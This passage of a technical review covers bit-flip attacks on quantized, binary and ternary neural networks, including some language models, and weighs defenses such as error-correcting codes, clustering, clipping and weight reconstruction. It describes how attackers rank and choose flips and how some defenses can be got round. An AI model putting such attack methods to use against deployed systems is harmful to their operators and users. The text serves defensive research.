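Progressive bit search is poorly suited to these networks because its gradients are only approximations here and it tests one flip at a time. If a neuron's input sum is far from its threshold, its output doesn't change until several flips have accumulated.

*Bit-by-Bit* (Kundu, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduced a search that avoids the second problem. The search narrows the candidates to about 1,000 weights with unusually large gradients in the most sensitive layers, then evaluates whole sets of flips, keeps the most damaging ones and recombines them. The main target was BinaryNet, a classifier with 10.3 million parameters and binary weights and activations. The table gives BinaryNet's accuracy after each attack.

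| Dataset | Clean | 50,000 random flips | Progressive bit search | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.07% | 91.9% | 45.2% (500 flips) | 42.1% (200 flips) |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 80.05% | 38.1% (740 flips) | 39.5% (400 flips) |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.7% | 98.5% | 42.8% (950 flips) | 31.48% (150 flips) |

The new search did more damage to the traffic-sign classifier than the earlier search, with less than a sixth of the flips. On CIFAR-10, it needed slightly more than half as many flips but did slightly less damage. Only the traffic-sign network became useless, with accuracy below 1% after 400 flips. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was still about four times chance. Flipping about one weight in 200 at random lowered accuracy by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

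The first and last layers were the most sensitive. In the Fashion-MNIST network, flipping the 200 highest-gradient weights in the first layer raised the loss to 0.79. Flipping the same number in the last layer raised it to 0.67, and the loss did not exceed 0.5 for any other layer. The last layer produces class scores with no threshold after it, so its errors affect the prediction directly. That would also explain why most of the flips in the 2021 tests of RA-BNN were in the last two layers.

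Kundu and colleagues also attacked six binary networks trained on ImageNet. QuickNet, the most accurate at 73.6%, was the most vulnerable, and XNOR-Net, the least accurate at 58.7%, was the most resistant. They attribute QuickNet's vulnerability to its parametric ReLU, which passes on real values instead of signs, and its depthwise convolutions, in which each filter processes a single channel. A 3×3 depthwise filter adds up only nine products, so each weight has a large effect on the sum.

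In BinaryBERT, a language model with binary weights, 1,500 flips halved accuracy on a sentence-comparison task. The study does not discuss RA-BNN as a defense, so how well a grown network would resist a search over sets of flips remains open.

### Networks made of lookup tables

Another design replaces weights with lookup tables. Each neuron reads K bits from the previous layer, treats them as an address in its table, and returns the bit stored there. The table's 2ᴷ entries are the neuron's parameters. A two-input table can represent any two-input logic gate, so networks built from gates such as AND and XOR are a special case. In the final layer, the network counts how many tables output 1 for each class and picks the class with the highest count.

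A lookup table for AND stores 0, 0, 0, 1 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. Flipping the second entry makes the table return 1 for the input 01 and leaves the other three outputs unchanged. In a six-input table, a flip changes the output for one of the 64 input patterns. Flipping a weight, however, changes the weighted sum whenever that weight's input is nonzero, although the binary activation may stay the same.

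Larger tables do not reduce the total error under random faults, because they also contain more bits to flip. At bit error rate p, the entry that the neuron reads is wrong with probability p, whatever the table's size. For a binary neuron with many inputs, the coin-toss model gives

$$P(\text{wrong sign}) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

| Bit error rate | Wrong outputs, wide binary neuron | Wrong outputs, lookup table |
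|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 6.4% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 10% |

The lookup table has the greatest advantage when faults are rare. Voting at the end gives more protection because scattered wrong votes tend to narrow the winning margin before they reverse it.

Bacellar and colleagues compared trained lookup-table networks with conventional ones on small tasks: recognizing handwritten digits, clothing, spoken keywords and faulty-machine sounds. At a bit error rate of 0.001, networks with 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point weights lost about 62% of accuracy on average, while the lookup-table networks lost essentially none. In a harsher test against standard convolutional networks, the floating-point versions had fallen to chance accuracy by an error rate of 0.01, and the binary version failed at a slightly higher rate. The lookup-table networks lost about 2% at a rate of 0.1 and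 8% at 0.2.

They are also tiny. The digit classifier takes up 6 kibibytes, compared with 25 for a binary network and 199 for an 8-bit one, so a bit error rate of 0.1 means only about 4,900 flips. The faults hit the table entries, not the wiring that determines which bits each table reads, so a device that keeps its wiring in ordinary memory would be vulnerable there too.

All of these flips were random. An attacker could instead target the entries that the network reads most often, or the tables whose outputs many later tables use. The training method already provides a way to rank entries, because it estimates how the loss would change if a given entry changed, as progressive bit search does for weights. Until somebody runs such a search, the lookup-table results show resistance only to faulty memory. Bacellar and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that lookup tables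 alone can replace a large convolutional network or transformer.

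## Ternary and other low-bit weights, and the bit patterns that store them

Adding zero as a third value lets a network switch a connection off, which usually makes ternary networks more accurate than binary ones of the same size. Storing a ternary weight takes two bits instead of one. Two bits have four patterns, so a designer has to choose which pattern represents each value and how to interpret the spare one. This choice does not affect accuracy when no bits are flipped, but it determines how much a single bit flip can change a weight.

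### Two codes for the same three values

The obvious choice is two's complement, in which the top bit b₁ counts for −2 and the bottom bit b₀ for 1. An alternative gives zero two patterns, by letting the top bit count for −1 instead:

$$w_{\text{two's complement}} = s\,(b_0 - 2b_1), \qquad w_{\text{two zeros}} = s\,(b_0 - b_1)$$

The table shows every possible flip, in units of the scale s.

| Stored pattern | Two's complement | Bottom bit flips | Top bit flips | Two zeros | Bottom bit flips | Top bit flips |
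|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | +1 | −2 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 01 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −2 (unused) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | −1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

In two's complement, flipping the top bit either reverses a weight's sign or turns 0 into −2, a value that the trained network never uses. In the two-zero code, every flip moves the weight by one step, and reversing a sign takes two flips. The program that writes the weights never has to use the second zero, 11, but the program that reads them must treat it as 0.

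*Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (Stanley-Marbell, Alaghi and colleagues, 2018) proposed a code with this property. It labeled the patterns differently (00 is +1, 11 is −1, and 01 and 10 are 0) and did not test the code on a network.

Whether ternary weights are safer than binary ones can depend on the code that stores them. Suppose again that a layer's weights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The ternary approximation with the smallest squared error has a scale of about 1.22σ. A top-bit flip in two's complement then changes a weight by 2.45σ, which is more than the 1.60σ of a binary flip, while a flip in the two-zero code changes it by only 1.22σ. Ternary weights compare less well under random faults, because each weight has two bits that can flip instead of one. At a bit error rate p, the expected squared change per weight is about 7.5pσ² in two's complement and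 3.0pσ² in the two-zero code, compared with 2.5pσ² for binary weights.

### Ternary weights in resistive memory

*Low Power In-Memory Implementation of Ternary Neural Networks with Resistive RAM-Based Synapse* (Laborieux, Bocquet and colleagues, 2020) studied a similar code in resistive memory, which stores data as the electrical resistance of tiny devices. Each weight uses two devices. Low resistance in the first and high in the second means +1, the reverse means −1, and high resistance in both means 0. As in the two-zero code, both devices must change to turn +1 into −1. The fourth combination, low resistance in both, is less safe. The design never writes it, but if a faulty device produced it, the circuit would probably read +1 or −1, depending on which resistance was lower.

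To read a weight, the circuit lets two charged outputs drain through the two devices and checks which drains first. If neither is clearly ahead after a fixed time (70 nanoseconds in the design, 50 in the measurements), the circuit reads the weight as 0. Laborieux and colleagues measured 109 pairs of devices on a test chip and found no sharp boundary between zero and nonzero weights. The circuit is therefore more likely to confuse 0 with +1 or −1 than to reverse a sign.

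They then simulated both kinds of mistake in a CIFAR-10 classifier with ternary weights and activations. Accuracy began to fall at an error rate about ten times higher for mistakes involving zero than for sign reversals. A sign reversal changes the weight by twice as much, so the squared estimate predicts only a factor of four. The ternary activations may explain the rest of the difference, since they absorb small changes in a neuron's sum much as binary ones do.

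This gives a rough estimate of how much the two-zero code would help against random faults. In two's complement, a bit error rate of p reverses the sign of a fraction p of the nonzero weights. With two zeros, it sets a fraction 2p of the nonzero weights to 0. If a network tolerates ten times as many weights set to 0 as sign reversals, it tolerates about five times the bit error rate. The squared changes above suggest a factor of 2.5. An attacker who chooses the flips would need perhaps two to four times as many, since each flip moves a weight half as far.

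### Packing several weights into a byte

Two bits per weight is slightly wasteful, because three values carry only log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information. Five ternary weights have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, which fit into the 256 patterns of one byte and bring the cost down to 1.6 bits per weight. A simple way to pack them is to add 1 to each weight and read the results as the digits of a number in base 3:

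$$N = \sum_{i=0}^{4} 3^{i}\,(w_i + 1)$$

Five zeros give N = 121, or 01111001 in binary. Flipping bit 6 subtracts 64 and leaves 57, which decodes from the highest digit to the lowest as −1, +1, −1, 0, −1, so one flip changes four weights. The other flips in this byte change one, two or four weights, except for the top bit, which produces 249, outside the code. A flip can also reverse a sign. Five weights of −1 give N = 0, and flipping bit 1 makes it 2, which turns the last weight into +1.

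No other assignment of bit patterns would restore the one-step guarantee. Going from five weights of −1 to five of +1 takes ten steps, but two bytes differ in at most eight bits, so when those bits are flipped one at a time, at least one flip must move the weights by more than one step in total.

This choice also arises, at a much larger scale, in ternary language models such as Microsoft's BitNet b1.58. llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers, has a format of each kind. One packs five weights into a byte. The other uses two bits per weight, stores −1, 0 and +1 as 00, 01 and 10, and subtracts 1 when reading. It therefore reads the spare pattern 11 as +2, and bit flips change its weights by as much as they do in two's complement. Switching this format to the two-zero code would take no extra memory.

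Nobody appears to have published a bit-flip test on a BitNet-type model. Results for 8-bit language models suggest that such a test would need many runs. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials of random flips in OPT-125M, a small language model, at a bit error rate of 0.0003. Most trials left its perplexity near normal, but 26 raised it above 100, and the worst reached 6,442. In some of the bad trials, flipping a single bit reproduced the collapse. Ternary storage would prevent unusually large weights but not unusually large activations, so it is hard to guess how often a ternary model would fail this way.

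### Codewords that are many flips apart

The two-zero encoding does not scale to wider weights. If each bit flip may move a weight by only one step, the code needs at least as many bits as there are steps between the lowest and highest values. Ternary weights have two steps and already use two bits, but a 4-bit weight would need 15 bits and an 8-bit weight would need 255.

*DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) replaces each weight with a longer codeword, chosen so that a few bit flips never turn one codeword into another. In 4-bit two's complement, 5 is 0101 and −3 is 1101, so a single flip turns one into the other. DeepNcode's 7-bit code stores 5 as 0101110 and −3 as 1010001, which differ in all seven bits.

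They ran 7,500 attacks on unprotected networks and recorded every changed weight to decide which values should have the codewords furthest apart. About 71% of the changes in 4-bit networks and 80% in 8-bit networks involved the most significant bit. Two values that differ only in that bit therefore get codewords that are as far apart as possible. The codes belong to the Hamming family, a standard set of error-detecting codes, and the network doesn't need retraining to use them.

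| Original weight | Bits stored | Extra memory | Fewest flips between valid codewords | Average increase in flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 7 | 75% | 3 | 6.6× |
| 4-bit | 8 | 100% | 4 | 7.5× |
| 4-bit | 9 | 125% | 4 | 7.6× |
| 8-bit | 12 | 50% | 3 | 11.3× |
| 8-bit | 13 | 62.5% | 4 | 11.4× |
| 8-bit | 14 | 75% | 4 | 12.4× |

These increases are close to what Velčický and colleagues had predicted from the distances between codewords, about 6 times for 4-bit weights and 11 times for 8-bit ones. The 9-bit code is hard to justify because it takes up 2.25 times the weights' original memory and gains almost nothing over the 8-bit code. The 8-bit code is more attractive because it uses the same memory as an ordinary 8-bit network. Its drawback is any accuracy the network loses by going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights.

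Velčický and colleagues calculated these increases from attacks on unprotected networks, by counting how many flips the same weight changes would take in the new code. An attacker who knew the code would choose different changes. In the 7-bit code, turning 0 into −8 takes seven flips, but turning it into −7 takes only three and does nearly as much damage. Three flips can also turn 7 into −8, a change of 15 steps, whereas a single flip in two's complement changes a weight by at most 8. The code guarantees three or four flips for every weight the attacker changes, but the six- to twelvefold increases depend on the attacker ignoring the code.

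Even this guarantee holds only if the decoder rejects invalid codewords. A decoder that instead replaces them with the nearest valid codeword repairs any single flip, but two flips in a 7-bit codeword always produce a wrong weight, because every 7-bit pattern is either valid or one flip away from a valid codeword. Rejecting invalid codewords avoids this, but a single flip then stops the network unless it has a clean copy to recover from.

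Decoding the weights of ResNet-20 also took about 0.3 milliseconds, compared with 0.8 for running the network once, so Velčický and colleagues suggest decoding only once every 1,000 runs. Between decodings, the network would use the decoded weights for almost a second, during which a single flip could still reverse a weight's sign. They cite a Rowhammer rate of about 0.31 flips per second, at which an attacker usually wouldn't manage a flip before the next decoding. Defending against a faster attack would require decoding more often or keeping the decoded weights in memory that the attacker can't reach.

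### What changes between eight bits and three

The same experiments also compare 4-bit and 8-bit weights without any special code. With the usual scale, flipping the top bit of a b-bit weight changes it by $2^{b-1}/(2^{b-1}-1)$ times the layer's largest weight. This factor is 1.01 for 8-bit weights, 1.14 for 4-bit, 1.33 for 3-bit and 2 for 2-bit, so narrower weights should be slightly easier to attack. On ResNet-20, the 4-bit weights were easier to attack than the 8-bit weights in the untargeted attack and in three forms of *T-BFA*, the targeted attack by Rakin and colleagues.

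| Attack on ResNet-20 | Average flips, 8-bit | Average flips, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 19.0 | 14.9 |
| All images to one class | 21.9 | 19.9 |
| One class to another | 13.8 | 12.0 |
| One class to another, stealthy | 16.3 | 15.3 |

The 4-bit network needed 6% to 22% fewer flips, and the formula predicts about 12%. But the pattern reversed on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, where the untargeted attack needed 171 flips on average at 4 bits and only 104 at 8 bits. A hundred untargeted attacks on the same 8-bit ResNet-20 took between 8 and 57 flips each, so a comparison based on one attack per bit width could easily pick the wrong width as more resistant.

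In *LEAN*, Rahaman and Bhunia (2026) found a much larger difference between 8-bit and 3-bit weights in networks they had trained to resist flips. Their training method measures a weight's sensitivity as progressive bit search does, by the gradient of the loss with respect to its sign bit (the weight's gradient times the size of the flip). In an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the most sensitive 1% of weights account for about 20% of the total sensitivity. LEAN adds two penalties to the loss during ten epochs of further training. One penalizes weights above their layer's 99th percentile in size, which shrinks the scale s, as weight clipping does. The other penalizes the average sensitivity of the most sensitive 1%, which lowers their gradients. Across nine image classifiers, the number of highly sensitive weights fell by a factor of 5 to 13, and accuracy fell by at most half a percentage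 point.

A network could also learn to have small gradients without becoming safer, which would make a search that ranks bits by gradient unreliable. Rahaman and Bhunia therefore flipped sign bits one at a time and measured the loss. The 100 most harmful flips they found raised the loss by an average of 0.031 in the original network and 0.009 after LEAN. The size penalty alone reduced the average increase to 0.012. The gradient penalty alone left it at 0.030, and a stronger version made the gradients look much better but left the increase at 0.031. Most of the benefit at 8 bits thus comes from flips changing the weights less.

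LEAN alone only delays an attack. Rahaman and Bhunia combine it with an error-correcting code, which uses parity bits to find and repair a limited number of wrong bits in each block. The code protects the top four bits of the most sensitive 1% of weights and stores the parity bits in the lowest bits of insensitive weights, so it needs no extra memory. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, under progressive bit search.

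| Weights and protection | 25 flips | 50 flips | 100 flips | 200 flips | 500 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, ordinary training, no code | 11 | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| 8-bit, LEAN, no code | 36 | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| 8-bit, ordinary training, 1% code | – | – | 93 | 26 | 10 |
| 8-bit, LEAN, 1% code | – | – | 95 | 95 | 94 |
| 3.29-bit, LEAN, 1% code | 91 | 68 | 14 | – | – |
| 3.29-bit, LEAN, with the changes below | – | – | 94 | 94 | 90 |

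The 94% accuracy after 500 flips held in two of three training runs. In the third, accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 300 and 500 flips. The 8-bit tests also assumed, without simulating the repairs, that the code would fix every flip in a covered bit.

The 3.29-bit network keeps its most sensitive 1% of weights at 8 bits, gives the next groups 6 or 4 bits, and stores the rest at 3 bits. The average excludes the record of each weight's width, which adds one to two bits per weight unless the designer assigns widths in blocks. Rahaman and Bhunia explain the network's weakness by noting that, at 3 bits, flipping the sign bit of nearly any weight changes it by as much as its full size. Protecting 1% of the weights therefore leaves many others to attack.

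This is true, but it doesn't distinguish 3-bit weights from 8-bit ones. By the formula above, a sign flip at 8 bits also changes any weight by about the size of the layer's largest weight, and at 3 bits the change is only a third larger. The choice of protected weights probably mattered too. The protected 1% were chosen by their sensitivity before the network was converted to the low-bit format, so they may not have been the most dangerous 1% afterwards.

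Rahaman and Bhunia made three changes to fix this, including ranking the weights by the damage that flips do in the stored format and setting each scale by the 0.99 quantile of the weights' sizes instead of the largest weight. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.9 but 99% are below 0.3. The 3-bit scale falls from 0.3 to 0.1, so a sign flip, which changes a weight by four steps, changes it by 0.4 instead of 1.2. The few weights above 0.3 are reduced to 0.3. In the tested networks, using the quantile made each low-bit flip two to four times smaller.

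The third change was a second error-correcting code, for the sign bits. Each block contains 1,023 sign bits from weights scattered across the network. The code can repair up to 19 errors per block and adds 0.19 bits of storage per weight. To keep one particularly harmful flip from being repaired, an attacker has to flip at least 19 other sign bits in the same block, and most of those do little damage because the block is a random sample. If neighboring weights shared a block, the other flips could be almost as harmful as the first.

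With all three changes, the four CIFAR-10 networks kept 86% to 93% accuracy after 500 flips. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell from 77.2% to 71.8%, mostly because of the smaller scales and the new ranking, and 100 flips then reduced it to 8%. With a stronger code and a larger 8-bit group, at 4.09 bits per weight, the network kept 59% accuracy after 500 flips.

The attacker in these tests knew the error-correcting code but chose flips greedily. Once a block contains more errors than its code can repair, all of them usually take effect, so a better attacker could search for the 20 most harmful sign bits in a single block. Rahaman and Bhunia acknowledge that a search planned across blocks might do more damage.

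Their results for language models are preliminary. Without a code, ten bit flips destroyed all three 8-bit models they tried, with or without LEAN. With the 1% code, 100 flips raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B from about 12 to 210 after ordinary training and to 61 after LEAN.

*SANAI* (2026) reports better results for language models from error correction alone. It embeds parity in the weights and uses a key to scatter the weights of each block. Random errors made unprotected models useless at every tested rate, but the perplexity of protected models stayed close to normal up to a bit error rate of 6%. Three protected models with 7 to 13 billion parameters showed no measurable change even at 8%. The scattered code also fully repaired the damage from every AttentionBreaker attack in one set of tests. An attacker without the key can't tell which weights share a block, and so can't concentrate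 flips there, but anyone who obtains the key can.

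## Clustering, clipping and averaging weights

In an 8-bit layer, flipping the top bit of any weight changes it by about the magnitude of the layer's largest weight. Bringing the largest weight closer to the typical one can therefore make flips less harmful without reducing the number of bits. Piecewise clustering and weight clipping both do this during training. Weight reconstruction is applied when the network runs. It averages and clips groups of stored weights, so that an error in one weight is spread across its neighbors and changes each of them only slightly.

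### How piecewise clustering works

He and colleagues proposed piecewise clustering as a relaxed form of binary weights. During training it adds a penalty to the classification loss, which Park, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *ZeBRA*, write as

$$\lambda \sum_{l} \left( \lVert \theta_l^{+} - \operatorname{mean}(\theta_l^{+}) \rVert_2 + \lVert \theta_l^{-} - \operatorname{mean}(\theta_l^{-}) \rVert_2 \right)$$

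Here θ⁺ stands for the positive weights of layer l and θ⁻ for the negative ones. The double bars mean the square root of the summed squares, so each term measures how far the weights of one sign lie from their own mean, μ. For a positive weight, the penalty's gradient is

$$\lambda\,\frac{\theta_i - \mu}{\lVert \theta^{+} - \mu \rVert_2}$$

Training moves each weight against this gradient, so the weights furthest from the mean move towards it fastest. Suppose a layer's positive weights are 0.02, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.40, with a mean of 0.16. Their gradients are −0.49λ, −0.21λ, −0.14λ and +0.84λ, so the largest weight shrinks and the other three grow more slowly. The gradients add up to zero, so the penalty does not change the mean, and the classification loss determines its final value.

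If training moves each weight halfway to the mean, the weights become 0.09, 0.13, 0.14 and 0.28. Provided no negative weight is larger in magnitude, flipping the top bit of any weight in the layer then changes it by about 0.28, or 1.8 times the mean, down from about 0.40, or 2.5 times the mean.

The coefficient λ sets how strongly training favors tight clusters over classification accuracy. When λ is zero, training is ordinary. A large enough value would pull the weights to their two means, making the layer nearly binary. The code released by elliothe uses 0.001 and includes a warning against applying the penalty to binary networks, whose weights already take only two values.

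Clustering is usually said to help because it replaces the bell-shaped distribution of weights with one that has two peaks, which leaves few weights near zero. According to Park and colleagues, He and colleagues noticed that the attack tends to pick small weights and make them very large in magnitude, for example by turning 0 into −128.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a top-bit flip moves every weight by 128 steps, whatever its value. It turns 0 into −128 and 60 into −68, and for the same input, both flips change the layer's output by the same amount. The attack may pick small weights mostly because most weights are small. If the weights follow a normal distribution and the largest is four standard deviations from zero, about 68% of them lie in the inner quarter of the range. Clustering probably helps more by shrinking the largest weights, which makes each of the 128 steps smaller.

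The penalty lowers clean accuracy at eight bits, as Park and colleagues found when they trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with several coefficients.

| Bits per weight | λ = 0 | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.0005 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.41% | 92.06% | 91.64% | 91.06% |
| 6 | 92.18% | 91.78% | 91.29% | 90.87% |
| 4 | 87.59% | 88.87% | 90.23% | 89.33% |

At eight bits, clustering with the usual coefficient of 0.001 lowers accuracy by 1.35 percentage points, which means about 18% more mistakes. The loss was smaller with He and colleagues' configuration, for which Rakin and colleagues measured 91.29% accuracy with clustering and 91.9% without.

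Clustering raised the accuracy at four bits. This makes sense because reducing the largest weight gives finer steps, and rounding matters more with only 16 values. But Rakin and colleagues reached 91.33% with an ordinary 4-bit ResNet-20, so the 87.59% starting point may just be unusually low.

### Attacks on clustered networks

The 19.3-fold gain that He and colleagues reported for ResNet-20 matches the count for binary weights, so it isn't evidence for clustering. Park and colleagues tested clustered networks separately, using the standard progressive bit search on real images and ZeBRA, an attack that needs no real data. ZeBRA adjusts random images until their statistics inside the network match those stored in the normalization layers, then runs the same search on them. If one batch gives a poor attack, ZeBRA can make another.

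Across their clustered ResNet-20 networks, reducing accuracy to chance took an average of 38.7 flips with the standard search, which uses real images, and 22.4 with ZeBRA. For the unclustered versions, the averages over the three bit widths were 23.8 and 11.6, so clustering multiplied the number of flips by roughly 1.6 to 1.9. The averages for the standard search are somewhat uncertain because Park and colleagues stopped each run on the unclustered networks at 50 flips, and about a quarter of their runs on CIFAR-10 networks had not succeeded by then. Still, ZeBRA needed fewer flips on the clustered networks than the standard search needed on an unprotected 8-bit network (30.3), so a better choice of images can cancel the whole benefit of clustering.

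Results for targeted attacks are less consistent. Rakin and colleagues summarize their results as a twofold increase in flips, but their measurements show this only for the stealthy attack.

| Attack on 8-bit ResNet-20 | Flips, ordinary | Flips, clustered | Success rate, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images to one class | 5.2 | 5.6 | 100% |
| One class to another | 4.4 | 3.0 | 100% |
| One class to another, stealthy | 3.6 | 8.6 | 97.84% |

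The stealthy attack also left accuracy on other images at about 66% on both networks, so clustering did not make the attack easier to notice. The attack on all images needed 35.5 flips when the weights were binary, so lightly pulling weights toward two values gives very little of the protection of binary weights.

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, found larger gains. Their attacker wants a particular image misclassified as a chosen class, with other images unaffected. The attack changes only the final-layer weights that produce the scores for the image's true class and the chosen class. It selects all the flips together rather than one at a time, under a limit on their number. They attacked 1,000 images per dataset with this method and several older ones, and compared clustering with doubling the network's width.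 All the networks in the table are 8-bit ResNets.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Flips, Bai and colleagues | Flips, T-BFA | Flips, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.16% | 5.6 | 9.9 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10, clustered | 91.01% | 18.9 | 45.5 | 52.8 |
| CIFAR-10, double width | 94.29% | 8.8 | 17.9 | 49.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 69.50% | 7.4 | 24.6 | 18.5 |
| ImageNet, clustered | 63.62% | 51.1 | 273.6 | 107.6 |
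| ImageNet, double width | 71.35% | 8.5 | 40.2 | 20.0 |

Clustering multiplied the number of flips needed by 2 to 4.6 on CIFAR-10 and by about 6 to 11 on ImageNet, while doubling the width always multiplied it by slightly less than 2. Bai and colleagues' own attack still succeeded on every image against all these networks. Clustering clearly disrupted only one attack, which plants a response to a trigger pattern. That attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.3% to 52.3%, and it was also one of the least efficient, at about 250 flips.

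Clustering reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet by 5.9 points, much more than the CIFAR-10 results would suggest. Doubling the width raised clean accuracy by almost two points. Bai and colleagues used the same coefficient, 0.001, on both datasets, and a smaller one might have been a better compromise for ImageNet.

The figure of 51.1 flips may also overstate how many the attack needed. For the clustered ImageNet network, Bai and colleagues set the initial limit to 50 flips, and the counts varied little around it (the standard deviation was 4.3), so the attack may have used most of the flips it was allowed even if fewer would have been enough.

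The 4.6-fold increase for T-BFA on CIFAR-10 is hard to reconcile with the much smaller changes that Rakin and colleagues measured for the same family of attacks. Redirecting one image is a different task from redirecting a class. The two groups also trained their networks separately, so the penalty may have clustered the final layer more tightly in one group's networks than in the other's. Measuring the ratio of the largest to the typical weight in each final layer would help settle this.

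### Clipping weights during training

Weight clipping sets a limit $w_{\max}$ and cuts off any weight beyond it. In *On Mitigating Random and Adversarial Bit Errors* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2020), the limit also determines the scale of an m-bit weight:

$$s = \frac{w_{\max}}{2^{m-1}-1}$$

With eight-bit weights, flipping the top bit changes a weight by 0.151 if the clipping limit is 0.15 (a step size s of about 0.0012), and by 0.605 if the limit is 0.6.

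A smaller limit helps only if the typical weight doesn't shrink along with it. Dividing all of a layer's weights by four also divides the limit and the scale by four, so the stored integers stay the same and every flip does the same relative damage as before. If a normalization layer follows, it rescales the sums, so the network's answers stay the same too.

Training tends to prevent that. The usual classification loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, which favors larger scores and, where nothing rescales them, larger weights. Once the biggest weights reach the limit, the network can only produce larger sums by increasing the others. Suppose a neuron's inputs are all 1 and it needs a sum of 1.2. Without clipping, it might use one weight of 0.6 and six of 0.1. With a limit of 0.15, it needs at least eight weights. A top-bit flip changes the sum by half without clipping,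 but by only about an eighth with it.

How much this helps depends on how well the weights fill the allowed range. For random faults at bit error rate p, the expected squared change in an 8-bit weight is

$$p\,s^2 \sum_{k=0}^{7} 4^{k} \approx 1.35\,p\,w_{\max}^2$$

The next table compares this error with the layer's mean squared weight, and the top-bit change with the square root of that mean.

| Weights in the layer | Top-bit change, relative to typical weight | Squared error at p = 1%, relative to squared weight |
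|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, normal distribution, limit at 4σ | 4.0 | 22% |
| 8-bit, spread evenly over the range | 1.7 | 4.1% |
| 8-bit, all at plus or minus the limit | 1.0 | 1.4% |
| Binary | 2.0 | 4.0% |

By this measure, 8-bit weights that fill their range evenly withstand random flips about as well as binary weights. Weights that are all at the limits of that range do better, because flipping the top bit of 127 gives −1, which is close to zero, whereas flipping a binary weight reverses its sign. Trained networks are unlikely to reach that extreme, but the table suggests that much of the protection from binary weights comes from their equal magnitudes rather than from their having only one bit.

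Stutz and colleagues clip the weights and also inject bit errors during training. At each step, the program runs the network once with intact weights and once with flipped bits, then uses the gradients from both runs to update the floating-point copy of the weights. Because it draws new random flips at each step, the network can't adapt to one pattern. Earlier methods trained on the faults of a specific chip, so each chip and operating voltage needed its own network.

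The main purpose is to save energy. Memory uses less power at a lower voltage but has more bit errors. In one design that Stutz and colleagues cite, accepting errors in 1% of the bits lowers the energy of each memory access by roughly 30%. About 8% of 8-bit weights then contain at least one wrong bit. On CIFAR-10, Stutz and colleagues found that clipping weights to ±0.15 and training with random bit errors clearly improved resistance to these errors.

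Stutz and colleagues also trained networks against bit flips chosen by an attacker, an approach that He and colleagues had argued doesn't work. The attacker sees the weights and gradients and may flip a set share of all bits, but at most one in each weight. To choose the flips, the attacker nudges the weights in the direction that raises the loss, selects the weights that moved furthest, and flips the highest bit that changed in each. They report that training on these flips significantly improved resistance on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

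They describe the search as very sensitive to its settings, so it may miss a weak spot in a network that survives it. The flip budgets are also much larger than those of progressive bit search. In a network with 5.5 million 8-bit weights, a budget of 0.01% of the bits allows 4,400 flips, while progressive bit search usually needs a few dozen against an unprotected network. It would be remarkable for a network to survive thousands of well-chosen flips, so it makes sense to check first how well the search chose them.

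### Reconstructing weights from their neighbors

Li and colleagues proposed weight reconstruction in 2020. Before a layer uses its stored weights, the program divides them into groups, computes the mean of each group and limits how far any weight may lie from that mean. In a simplified version with a limit of 9, a group of eight stored integers has a mean of 1, and every weight lies within 9 of it. With no flips, reconstruction leaves the group unchanged. Then the top bit of the fourth weight flips.

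| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | −4 | 10 | 2 | −8 | 5 | −3 | 0 |
| Stored after the flip | 6 | −4 | 10 | −126 | −8 | 5 | −3 | 0 |
| Used after reconstruction | −6 | −6 | −6 | −24 | −8 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The flip lowers the mean from 1 to −15, and clipping brings every weight to within 9 of the new mean. The damaged weight now differs from its original value by 26 instead of 128, but six of the other seven weights also change, by up to 16. The sum of squared errors falls by a factor of 13.

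That figure may overstate how well the defense works. If all eight inputs are 1, the flip lowers the neuron's sum by 76 with the defense, which is 59% of the 128 it would lose without it. The errors are smaller, but nearly all have the same sign. A second flip in the group, which turns the first weight from 6 into −122, brings the total drop to 220, compared with 256 without the defense. The defense is weak because it uses the mean, which a single extreme value can shift a long way. The median of this group would have moved only from 1 to −1.5 after the first flip.

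Clipping can also reduce accuracy without an attack. In a real layer, some undamaged weights will lie further from their group's mean than the limit allows, and the program clips them too because it can't distinguish them from damaged ones. A tighter limit removes more of an attacker's change but also distorts more of the original weights.

A test can overstate the protection from weight reconstruction more easily than the protection from clustering or clipping. Clustering is already present in the stored weights, so anyone who runs a search on a clustered network automatically takes it into account. But the program does the reconstruction, so an attacker who copies the weights and leaves out the averaging will compute flips for a different network from the one that runs. In the example, this attacker expects one weight to change by 128, but it changes by 26, and six others that the attacker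 meant to leave alone also change. A targeted attack is likely to be disrupted most, since it has to push one class's score up while keeping the rest in balance.

An attacker who knows about the averaging can include it in their copy of the model and search again for bits to flip. Each flip then shifts a whole group of weights, and the search can favor groups whose inputs are usually active together, because the small errors there add up. Each flip has less effect than it would without averaging, but the attacker can again choose where that effect occurs.

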